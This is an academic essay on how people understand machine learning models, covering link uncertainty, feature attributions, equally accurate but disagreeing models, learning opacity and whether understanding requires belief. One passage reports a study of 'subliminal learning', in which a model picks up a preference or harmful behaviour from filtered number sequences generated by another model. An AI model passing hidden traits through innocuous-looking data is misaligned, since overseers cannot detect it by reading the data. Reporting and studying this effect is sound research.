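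Being able to read the model was only part of what helped the doctors find the problem. The curve for asthma shows that the model lowers the predicted risk, but the reason is the hospital's admissions policy, which isn't in the model. The doctors also noticed the pattern because it was surprising. They might have missed a false pattern that sounded plausible, since people readily accept plausible models. Because the pattern was real in the records, correcting it would probably make the model slightly worse on a held-out test.

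### Sullivan's argument from link uncertainty

The asthma case seems to show that people have to understand a model before they can use it to understand the world. Emily Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is a different one. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she starts with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling built from coins in 1971. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had more than 70% of its neighbours from the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although the rule let a coin stay where only 30% of its neighbours were its own kind.

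Every part of this model is open to inspection, but it shows only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. To give a how-actually explanation, which would show that they did, researchers needed evidence about why real people move house. Some limited evidence arrived only two decades later. Until then the model had what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon.

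Her argument about neural networks has five premises:

1. Understanding how a model works is different from understanding a phenomenon with its help.
2. People can lack many details of how a model works and still understand the phenomenon. A climate scientist doesn't need to know how her software computes factorials, and it doesn't matter which programming language somebody used for Schelling's model.
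3. Neural networks are not completely opaque. Their makers know how they trained and tested them, and can find out roughly which parts of an image a network relies on.
4. Some networks give us much more understanding than others that are just as opaque.
5. The networks that give more understanding have less link uncertainty.

She concludes that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main thing that prevents understanding.

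Three networks support the last two premises. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. There was already extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, and doctors decide which moles to remove largely by looking at them. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help a doctor understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, even though nobody knows the details of its calculation. This understanding is limited to patients like those in the training data, who were mostly white.

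Deep Patient is a middle case. It learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 diseases, including schizophrenia, more accurately than earlier methods. Yet it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its makers suspected that the tests for diabetes are too routine to distinguish one patient from another. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it's unclear how much its patterns reflect the diseases themselves.

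The third network predicted from photographs on dating websites whether people had described themselves as gay or straight. Its developers took its success as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan finds the link uncertainty vast in this case, although the network is no more opaque than the one for moles.

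### The replies

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reject the conclusion that opacity doesn't matter. They accept that link uncertainty matters, but argue that comparing three equally opaque networks can't show that opacity doesn't. Similarly, giving plants different amounts of water in the same dim light may show that water matters, but it doesn't show that the plants have enough light.

They also deny that a network is like a routine for computing factorials. We can ignore how software computes a factorial because we know exactly what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable definition of, say, which images show a handwritten 7. If each pixel is either black or white, there are $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) possible images of just 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a minute fraction of them. The function that a network computes is also too complicated to serve as a definition.

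Their main argument is that a network may succeed for the wrong reasons. Researchers can only partly explain why large networks do well on new data, when the same networks can also memorise examples with randomly shuffled labels. If we don't know which features a network uses, we can't rule out that it relies on accidental patterns in the data, in which case its success doesn't explain the phenomenon. Finding out which features it uses improves our understanding of the network and also reduces link uncertainty. Progress on one is often progress on the other, although Sullivan's argument treats them as separate.

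This seems right about the X-ray networks, because nobody could assess the link to the disease without finding out that the networks relied on the markers. In a later paper, Sullivan again describes opacity as largely a problem of connecting a model to its target, but adds that the higher-level features the model relies on matter, not its inner details. That comes close to her critics' position, since which features a model relies on is a fact about the model. She and her critics still disagree mostly about how much detail people need.

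Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that both the diagnosis and the comparison with Schelling's coins are mistaken. Schelling's model proposes a mechanism but lacks data, whereas a network starts from data. The network may well have discovered a real dependence, but we don't know the chain of causes behind it, which Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. This term fits the melanoma case better than Sullivan's. The link between how moles look and whether they are cancerous is well established, but a doctor can't learn from the network why cancerous moles look as they do.

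Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, holds that to understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must also accept it, have good reasons to accept it, and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different conditions.

Suppose a network correctly forecasts a storm. We can write its forecast as an argument: the air had a certain temperature and pressure yesterday; the weather depends on these in the way the network computes; so there will be a storm. The argument may be sound, but it explains the storm only if the second premise can be broken down into laws, causes or a mechanism. A traditional weather simulation meets this condition because programmers built the laws of fluid motion into it. A network might have learned something equivalent, but the scientists who trained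 it usually can't tell whether it has.

There are exceptions, but they rely on prior knowledge. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it, but they had already built Newton's second and third laws into the design. Beisbart sums up such cases as "explanation in, explanation out".

The same test applies to transparent models. Using the readmission rule, we can argue that the patient will probably return, since she is 74 and had three admissions, and patients over 70 with at least two admissions usually return. This argument isn't an explanation, because we still need to explain why such patients usually return. Opacity can make it harder to find an explanation inside a model, but a transparent model may not contain one either.

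### True to the model or true to the data

If it helps to know which features a model relies on, the obvious next step is to measure how much each one contributes. Many researchers use Shapley values, which come from game theory. They divide the difference between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction among the patient's features. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$. With two features, the share of feature 1 is

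$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big],$$

which is the average effect of learning feature 1 before and after feature 2.

Suppose a hospital records whether each patient uses a walking frame and whether a doctor has judged them frail. Half the patients are frail, and exactly those patients use frames. The model uses only the frame record, and predicts a 30% risk of readmission for patients with a frame and 10% for everyone else. The average prediction is 20%, so the prediction for a frail patient with a frame is 10 points above average, and those 10 points are to be divided between the two features.

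The answer depends on what we expect if we know only that she is frail. One method fills in whether she has a frame by drawing at random from all the records, ignoring any link with frailty, and gives 20%. Another draws only from the records of frail patients, who all have frames, and gives 30%.

| Way to fill in the missing feature | Walking frame | Frailty |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all patients | 10 points | 0 points |
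| From patients who share the known feature | 5 points | 5 points |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice. Giving all 10 points to the frame is true to the model, because changing the entry for frailty never changes the prediction. But it isn't true to the data, in which frailty predicts readmission exactly as well as the frame does. Splitting the points is true to the data, but it wrongly suggests that the model uses frailty. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing by purpose. A bank that wants to know what drives its credit model needs an attribution that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs one that is true to the data.

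Neither attribution identifies a cause. A doctor who read the first row as a fact about patients might take away their walking frames, and the patients would probably fall and come back sooner. To separate the effect of frames from that of frailty, researchers would have to find or create cases where patients have only one of the two.

Oh and Jin argue that this difficulty is general. Scientists often train an accurate network, use a faithful method to find out what it relies on, and present the result as a discovery about the world. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does, so improving them doesn't justify presenting the result as a discovery about the world.

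Chest X-rays illustrate why more testing may not help. Suppose that at every hospital researchers can reach, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that detects posture will then make the same predictions as one that detects disease, so both will score the same on every test. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient lying like a healthy one, and they have none. They would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and either would require them to already know something about posture and disease.

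Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right about every possible input. A second model could give the same answers through entirely different internal steps. A faithful interpretability method could describe both models perfectly, but at most one of the descriptions would match how the phenomenon works. A scientist who happened to have the matching model would believe something true, but only by luck.

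This argument is convincing about hidden mechanisms, but less so about causes if the inputs include what people do. A model that correctly predicted deaths for every combination of asthma and treatment, including treatments that doctors assigned at random, would contain true information about what treatment does, whatever its internal steps. Oh and Jin would probably answer that the experiment justifies the causal claim, not the model's accuracy on ordinary records. They also accept that an accurate model can suggest hypotheses if scientists have independent theory or evidence to check them against.

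### Equally accurate models that disagree

Real models can predict equally well in different ways. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In his example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation. Several of the best choices may have error rates within 1% of each other, yet each implies that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

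Suppose the hospital has a second rule that flags patients who live alone and take at least eight medicines, and it also makes 60 mistakes on the 500 held-out patients. When two yes-or-no rules disagree about a patient, exactly one of them is wrong. So if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap, the rules disagree about 120 patients, or 24%. If they overlap completely, the rules agree about everyone, even though one uses age and admissions and the other uses medicines and living alone.

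The first rule might lead a manager to keep older patients in hospital longer, and the second to pay for home visits. The test doesn't show which plan is better. An applicant or a patient can have a similar problem with a single decision. If the institution replaces its model with an equally accurate one, the reasons it gives may change, and sometimes the decision does too.

Breiman thought that people who draw conclusions about nature from one well-fitting model often overlook this. One remedy is to examine many good models together. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed measuring the least and the most that any accurate model of a given kind relies on a variable. In the example with walking frames, one accurate model uses only the frame and another uses only frailty, so the lowest value for each is zero. A researcher who checked the whole range would know not to conclude that frailty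 is irrelevant.

A variable that every accurate model needs is more likely to reflect a real dependence, but it may still be misleading about causes. In the pneumonia project, the readable rules and the logistic regression both predicted a lower risk for asthmatics, as did the additive model twenty years later. They all did so because they were trained on patients whose care had followed the same pattern of treatment.

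## Understanding how a model was learned

One feature of the pneumonia models comes from their training records, which reflected how the hospitals treated asthmatics. This explanation applies whichever learning algorithm the researchers used. Someone who asks how a model was learned may instead want to know what rule the algorithm follows, or what happened in a particular run.

All of this is easy to find out for the readmission rule. A full record of the run is a list of 45 totals, one for each candidate's mistakes. To check whether one patient influenced the choice, we can remove that patient and count again. Removing a patient lowers each total by one or leaves it unchanged. So if the chosen rule made at least two fewer mistakes than the next best, removing any single patient would not have changed the choice.

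The rule for training a neural network is easy to state, but the training run and the influence of the data are much harder to understand.

### One step of gradient descent

Two weights are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by $w$, multiplies the result by $v$, and returns $vwx$. Its only training example is a patient with $x = 1$ who came back to hospital, so the right answer is 1. The loss is half the squared error:

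$$L = \tfrac12 (vw - 1)^2.$$

Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, which controls the size of the step, the new weights are

$$w' = w - \eta\,(vw-1)\,v,\qquad v' = v - \eta\,(vw-1)\,w.$$

Let $w = 0.5$, $v = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The network returns 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, so $w$ rises to $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$ and $v$ rises to $1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.025$. The network now returns about 0.564, and the loss has fallen from 0.125 to about 0.095.

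The rule is easy to understand, but it is much less obvious where the run will end, because the loss is zero whenever $vw = 1$, and many pairs of weights satisfy that. If $w$ starts at 0.10, both weights end up close to 1 when $v$ starts at −0.09, and close to −1 when $v$ starts at −0.11. If $v$ starts at exactly −0.10, both weights shrink towards zero and the network never learns the answer.

A little algebra explains this. Adding the two updates gives

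$$w' + v' = (w+v)\,\big(1 - \eta\,(vw-1)\big),$$

and the last factor is positive when the steps are small. The sum of the weights therefore keeps the sign it started with. A programmer could use the update rule for years without noticing this, and nobody has algebra that does the same for every weight in a large network.

### Algorithmic transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the term *algorithmic transparency* for understanding at the level of the learning algorithm. With linear models, we know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution from any starting point, even on data we haven't seen. Lipton notes that deep learning has no such guarantee.

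Logistic regression is a good example if we add a penalty for large weights. Write $y_i = 1$ for a patient who came back and $y_i = -1$ for one who didn't. The algorithm minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda>0.$$

This function curves upwards in every direction, so its value halfway between two different settings of the weights is always below the average of its values at the two. If two settings both had the lowest possible loss, the point halfway between them would have a lower one, which is impossible. There is therefore only one minimum. (The penalty matters. Without it, if some weighted sum separates the two groups of patients perfectly, larger weights always reduce the loss and there is no minimum to reach.)

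The two-weight network fails the same test. Its loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but one half at their midpoint, (0, 0).

With penalised logistic regression, a programmer can tell which model a properly run algorithm will return without following the run or knowing the initial weights or the order of the examples. The model may still be hard to understand. *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier KDnuggets article by Lipton, describes a logistic regression with a million inputs, where the evidence for a prediction may be spread over all of them. It adds that users usually want to understand the model, not the algorithm.

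### Where learning opacity comes from

Philosophers have distinguished the finished network from its training in slightly different ways. In 2022 Florian Boge separated how a network changes in response to data from what it learns from the data, and argued that researchers can study either one alone. One team tracked how much information each layer kept about its input during training, which didn't require them to consider what the data were about. Another team removed information about a particle's mass from physics data to see whether a network could still detect the particle. They could do this without studying how the network changed during training.

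In 2023 Anders Søgaard called a network *training-opaque* if experts can't tell by inspection how its parameters came from its training data. Søgaard argued that size alone doesn't make a model training-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines simple probabilities, may have a million parameters, but each is a proportion that anyone could work out by counting records. A network with only two weights can be training-opaque if it learned from examples in a random order that nobody wrote down.

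*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines *learning opacity* broadly, as any lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. This includes large-scale features of training, such as how quickly the loss falls and what kind of minimum the network reaches. The paper contrasts learning opacity with *prediction opacity*, which concerns the finished model. To explain learning opacity, it compares training to complex systems in nature, such as the weather and animal populations, and identifies three sources.

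The first is sensitivity to the initial weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments that compared methods of drawing these weights at random. In a 2010 experiment, the choice of method made a difference of up to 12% in test error for one type of neuron. In a 2015 experiment, a network learned its task with one method but not with another, although both drew from the same family of distributions. These results show that the method of drawing the weights matters, but they don't show whether the exact values do.

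Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how much a network's exact weights affect the minimum it reaches. They made two copies of an image classifier, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same images, in the same order and with all other randomness identical. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different minima. They checked this by measuring how much the loss rose along a straight line between the two copies' final weights.

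A rise in loss doesn't prove that the two copies compute different functions. In the two-weight network, the loss rises between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), even though both points make identical predictions. Two larger networks can also be identical except for the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, but the rise in loss remained. The copies' internal activations also differed. Together, these results are good evidence that the copies had learned different functions, although a better method of matching neurons might still change the result.

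The sensitivity faded quickly. Just 0.5% of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, made a difference. The gap between the copies also didn't grow exponentially the way it does in the standard picture of a chaotic system.

Stein and Raidl's second source is feedback. The step for each weight depends on the current values of the others, and each step changes the others' next steps. In the example above, $w$ moved twice as far as $v$ because $v$ was twice as large. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be why researchers have no usable formula for the weights of a realistic network over time. Researchers instead run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of experiments that favour the result somebody wants, vague concepts, and findings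 that others can't reproduce.

But feedback alone can't be enough, because in logistic regression the step for each weight also depends on all the others, and we can still prove where training ends.

The third source is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. In a 2009 experiment, a network learned to recognise varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles after first training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Its final accuracy depended on when the researchers switched from the easy shapes to the hard ones. Stein and Raidl also cite Koh and Liang (2017), who flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images by making a change to one training image that was too small for a person to see.

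The second example is weaker evidence about neural network training than it looks, because Koh and Liang designed the alteration to have this effect and retrained only the network's last layer. Retraining only that layer amounts to logistic regression on fixed inputs, which has only one minimum. The experiment shows that a small change in the data can move that minimum a long way, so people may fail to anticipate the influence of data even when the algorithm is transparent in Lipton's sense.

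### Could learning opacity be irreducible?

A meteorologist can't measure today's weather exactly, so small errors spoil her forecasts. Stein and Raidl recognise that machine learning researchers don't have this problem. The researchers know the initial weights, the data and the update rule, and can run the training again. But they can't predict roughly what will happen without running it. Being able to do so is close to the test of intelligibility that de Regt and Dieks proposed for theories.

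Stein and Raidl argue that the three sources are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would change that process. They infer that some opacity may be irreducible, and that searching for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable algorithms from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

Feedback and extreme sensitivity to initial weights don't necessarily make the outcome of training unpredictable. The two-weight network has both, but we can still predict its final weights without running every step. When the steps are small, $w^2 - v^2$ hardly changes during training. It was −0.75 at the start of the worked example and about −0.748 after one step. Training ends when $vw = 1$, and the only positive weights that satisfy both conditions are about $w = 0.83$ and $v = 1.20$.

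*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes similar conserved quantities in much larger networks. It too argues that researchers have all the information they need about training, and that the obstacle is complexity. Physicists had the same difficulty with gases and dealt with it by predicting pressure and temperature instead of following each molecule.

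One regularity of this kind concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac12 s w^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness and $w$ the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent changes $w$ to

$$w' = (1-\eta s)\,w,$$

so if $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the weight overshoots by more each time. In experiments, the sharpness of real networks tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then stay near it. Researchers can partly explain why it stops there, because the growing oscillations push the network towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

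Theory also helps engineers make some choices in advance. They can now find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one, if they scale the initial weights and the steps in a particular way. This is the kind of practical foresight that Stein and Raidl say is missing, though it covers only a few of the choices engineers make.

Following the weights themselves during training is harder. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives equations that smooth out the weights' oscillations and accurately predict their path over a long period. But solving these equations takes too much computation for all but small networks on small datasets.

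I think Stein and Raidl are probably right about the individual weights of a large network, which we may never be able to predict without doing the training. They haven't shown the same for coarser features, and they suggest that choosing the right level of detail is a promising approach. Simon and colleagues admit that most large-scale measurements of networks don't seem to follow a simple law.

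### One algorithm, true and random labels

We could have a complete theory of the learning algorithm and still not know whether a particular model is true. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this most clearly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Then they replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels held no information about the photographs, and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

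| Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

These results are for a network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Guessing would score 10% on new images. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. A larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million randomly labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

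An engineer who understood the learning algorithm perfectly would still need to know something about the labels, or test the model on held-out data, to tell whether the model was any good.

With a small set of candidates, knowledge of the algorithm is worth more. Suppose the hospital chose its readmission rule using 5,000 past records. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one given rule's training error is off by at least $\varepsilon$, and the chance that any of the 45 is off by that much is at most 45 times this limit. Setting this to 5% gives

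$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 45/0.05)}{2\times 5000}}\approx 0.027.$$

The hospital can be 95% confident that all 45 rules, including the one it picked, have training error rates within 2.7 percentage points of their true error rates. If the rule it picked had made few mistakes on the 5,000 records, that would be good evidence that it would make few on new patients from the same source.

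A guarantee of this form is not useful for these networks because it would have to cover every function a network can compute. That includes the function learned from random labels, which made no mistakes in training but is wrong about 90% of new images. The guarantee would therefore have to allow a margin of about 90 percentage points between error on the training images and error on new ones.

Many researchers now think that, among the models that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent favours simple ones, such as those with small weights, and that simple models tend to do well on new cases. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that this view relies on older theorems that don't support it. Those theorems link good predictions to the simplicity of the whole set of candidates, as in the calculation for the 45 rules. No theorem makes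 the same link for the simplicity of a single model, so researchers still have to argue that simple models suit the problem at hand.

### Grokking

People can sometimes understand a training run better by studying the finished model. In 2022 Power and colleagues described small networks that fitted their training examples early but did badly on new ones until much later, when their performance on new examples suddenly became almost perfect. They called this *grokking*.

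Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two, except that the clock has 113 hours. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs of numbers to add, and the transformer trained on 30% of them.

They began with the finished network and worked out how it did the sums. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles of the two inputs, using a few different circles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score it gave to a possible answer $c$ was approximately a sum of terms of the form

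$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

with a different whole number $k$ for each circle. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer, while wrong answers score lower on at least some circles.

Once they knew what to look for, Nanda and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during training. They measured how well each copy performed using only these circular terms, and how much it depended on everything else. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built up the circular method while its answers to new sums were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly when the network lost the memorised ones, which happened because the training procedure penalised large weights.

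Stein and Raidl expect a better understanding of training to help people understand finished models. In this case, understanding the finished model helped explain training, since test scores alone would have suggested that the network learned the method all at once. Networks with different initial weights end up with different values of $k$, and the analysis doesn't explain why a given run ends up with its particular values.

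### Tracing a model back to its data

Data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes, as with the patient's record at the start. This is impractical for a network that takes weeks to train on billions of examples.

Statisticians have a shortcut for models with a single minimum. Let $\hat w$ be the final weights, $H$ the matrix that describes how the loss curves around them, and $\nabla\ell(z,\hat w)$ the slope of the loss on example $z$. Deleting $z$ from $n$ examples changes the weights by approximately

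$$\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat w).$$

Koh and Liang brought this method, known as influence functions, to modern machine learning. Its justification is weaker for deep networks, because retraining may lead to a different minimum for reasons unrelated to $z$. As the butterfly experiment showed, changing one initial weight can do this even when the data stays the same.

In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom largely overcame this problem by studying a single training run. Their method, MAGIC, keeps the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, and calculates how a small change in the importance of each example would have carried through every step of training. In their tests, it predicted the effects of removing examples nearly perfectly, whereas earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the actual effects. MAGIC requires a calculation back through the entire run for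 each of the model's predictions being explained. Its results also apply only to that run, and the same example might have mattered less with other initial weights.

For large models, there are methods that need less computation. Some of them treat a complicated network as if it were a simpler one that mathematicians can solve. Simon and colleagues (April 2026) count these methods among the practical uses of theory so far, but acknowledge that nobody has a theory of a whole large language model.

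Even when researchers know exactly which data a model learned from, they may be unable to see why that data had the effect it did. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

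They call this *subliminal learning*. When the numbers came from a model that had learned to give harmful answers, the second model also gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the first has moved from them by a small amount $\Delta$ in learning to love owls. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how the outputs on some set of inputs change with the weights. The first model's outputs on those inputs have then shifted by about $J\Delta$. If the second model takes a gradient step to copy them, using squared error, its weights move by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

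$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The second model therefore never moves away from the first and usually moves somewhat towards it, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem. It covers a single small step, while their experiments involved many, so it doesn't explain how strong the effect was.

To predict that training on these numbers would produce a preference for owls, a researcher would have to know which model generated them and what that model had started from, and she couldn't learn either by reading the numbers.

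## Whether a model can be understood without being believed

A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia can see that the rule would send asthmatics home, and reject it for that reason. Cases like this support a short argument for separating what a model says from whether it is true:

1. People reject some claims.
2. To reject a claim, a person has to grasp what it says.
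3. A person who rejects a claim doesn't believe it, and often has no reason to.

People can grasp a claim without believing it or having a reason to believe it. The asthma rule at least had support from hospital records, but nobody has any reason to think that rhinoceroses can fly.

The second premise has exceptions. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suggest that someone might disbelieve that an electron has no single location because they can't make sense of the idea. But the argument only requires that some rejections rest on understanding. The doctor's does, since she can say what the rule implies for a patient and what is wrong with it.

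The argument also doesn't settle whether the doctor briefly believed the rule before rejecting it, which experiments would have to test. Philosophers have raised two broader doubts, one about evidence and one about agreement.

### Knowing how to check a claim

The logical empiricists, who wanted to base all factual knowledge on observation, tied meaning to testing. Moritz Schlick held that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification. His *Meaning and Verification* (1936) uses the example of Einstein asking what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein answered by describing an experiment that would settle whether they did. Einstein's philosophical opponents insisted that they knew what the question meant without such an experiment.

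Rudolf Carnap accepted in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) that we have to understand a sentence before we can try to find out whether it is true. But he thought that the questions of what a sentence means and how we find out whether it is true have, in a sense, a single answer, because if we knew what it would be to find the sentence true, we would know what it means.

If Schlick and Carnap are right, understanding a model overlaps with understanding how to establish it, but the overlap is limited, so their view conflicts less than it might seem to with Rüping's advice to keep a model's content and its validity apart. The nurse knows she can check the readmission rule by seeing whether the patients it flags come back within 30 days and the others don't. She can know this before anyone has run the test, and she would understand the rule equally well if it made 400 mistakes instead of 60.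 Schlick's view also helps explain why "rhinoceroses can fly" is so easy to understand, since we know exactly what we would have to see to confirm it.

Neural networks are a harder case for verificationism, because anyone who can run a held-out test on a network seems to know how to verify it, and therefore to understand it. A verificationist can reply that knowing how to verify a claim means knowing which observations would count against it. The nurse knows that if a 69-year-old with ten admissions came back, the rule would be wrong about him. She doesn't know whether his return would count against the network until she enters his details and sees the prediction. With this reply, verificationism gives much the same result as de Regt and Dieks's test of foresight.

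Michael Dummett modified the view by requiring something weaker than conclusive verification. Crispin Wright explains in *Anti-realist Semantics* (1982) that Dummett objected to equating understanding with knowledge of truth conditions, because we could not detect whether some of those conditions held. For example, nobody could find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon. Dummett instead treated understanding a statement as the practical ability to recognise when someone would be justified in asserting it.

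This suits learned models, since nobody can check a rule against every future patient. But it could require too much of readers. Three mistakes in 25 patients and 60 in 500 are both error rates of 12%, but the larger test justifies more confidence. A nurse who didn't know this would be a poor judge of when to assert the rule, but it would be odd to say she misunderstood it.

Fermat's Last Theorem raises a similar problem. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. People understood this for more than 350 years before anyone proved it, and most people who understand it today couldn't recognise a correct proof, though they could recognise a counterexample. The most plausible version of Dummett's requirement is therefore only that a reader must be able to recognise some of what would count for or against a claim. The nurse meets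 this requirement without having any evidence for the rule or knowing why patients return.

### Charity

Donald Davidson's doubt comes from thinking about how we could interpret a speaker whose language nobody has translated. We can see which sentences she accepts and in what circumstances, but we don't know what her words mean or what she believes. Davidson argued in the 1970s that we can start only by assuming that most of her beliefs are, as far as we can tell, true. He called this the principle of charity.

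His example used two kinds of sailing boat, ketches and yawls, which both have two masts and differ mainly in where the rear one stands. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", he may well be using "yawl" for the boats that we call ketches. We then interpret him as using the word unusually rather than as having a false belief about the boat.

The principle of charity seems to imply that we can't understand people unless we agree with them about most things. If someone told us that rhinoceroses can fly, have feathers, weigh 20 grams and nest in hedges, we would conclude that "rhinoceros" is her word for some small bird, and that what she said was true. We could take her to be saying something false about rhinoceroses only if she were right about much else, such as their size and their horns.

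However, charity applies to a speaker's beliefs as a whole, so any one of them can still be false. The appeal to charity is even weaker for the readmission rule, because the hospital's file already defines the terms. Suppose a clerk reversed the rule, so that it predicted readmission for exactly the patients it now predicts will not be readmitted. The nurse would understand the reversed rule just as well, even though it would be wrong about 440 of the 500 held-out patients.

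People decide in advance what a network's outputs mean, but not what its internal activations mean. Although the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new photographs, their output for "cat" still meant "cat". A researcher who labels an activation "frailty" because it is high for frail patients is being charitable, since she has chosen a label that makes the activation mostly right. If it were high for healthy patients just as often, she would look for another label instead of concluding that the network was usually wrong about frailty.

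So on this evidence alone she could never discover that a network represents frailty and is wrong about it in most cases. But she doesn't have to accept the network's predictions about readmission. She might find that its activation for frailty is accurate and that the network predicts a low risk for frail patients, a prediction she can understand and still reject.

### Interrupted readers

Neither doubt shows that a reader has to believe a model to understand it, but she might still believe it automatically for a moment. René Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is an extra step.

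In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) noticed that the two views make the same predictions when people have time to finish thinking. Spinoza's view predicts that people who are interrupted will be left believing false statements, because they haven't reached the extra step of rejecting them.

To test this, they told 35 students that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, though the words were actually nonsense. Sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen for eight seconds each, and most were followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?", choosing between "true", "false", "no information" and "never seen".

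In a second experiment, students saw smiling men and learned which were really happy. The table gives the share of correct answers in both experiments.

| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Genuine smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Fake smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption harmed the students' memory only for what was false. This happened even when they learned that a smile was fake before they saw it, so a warning didn't help them withhold belief. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Merely reading a false sentence about glarks made them more likely to judge it true a few moments later.

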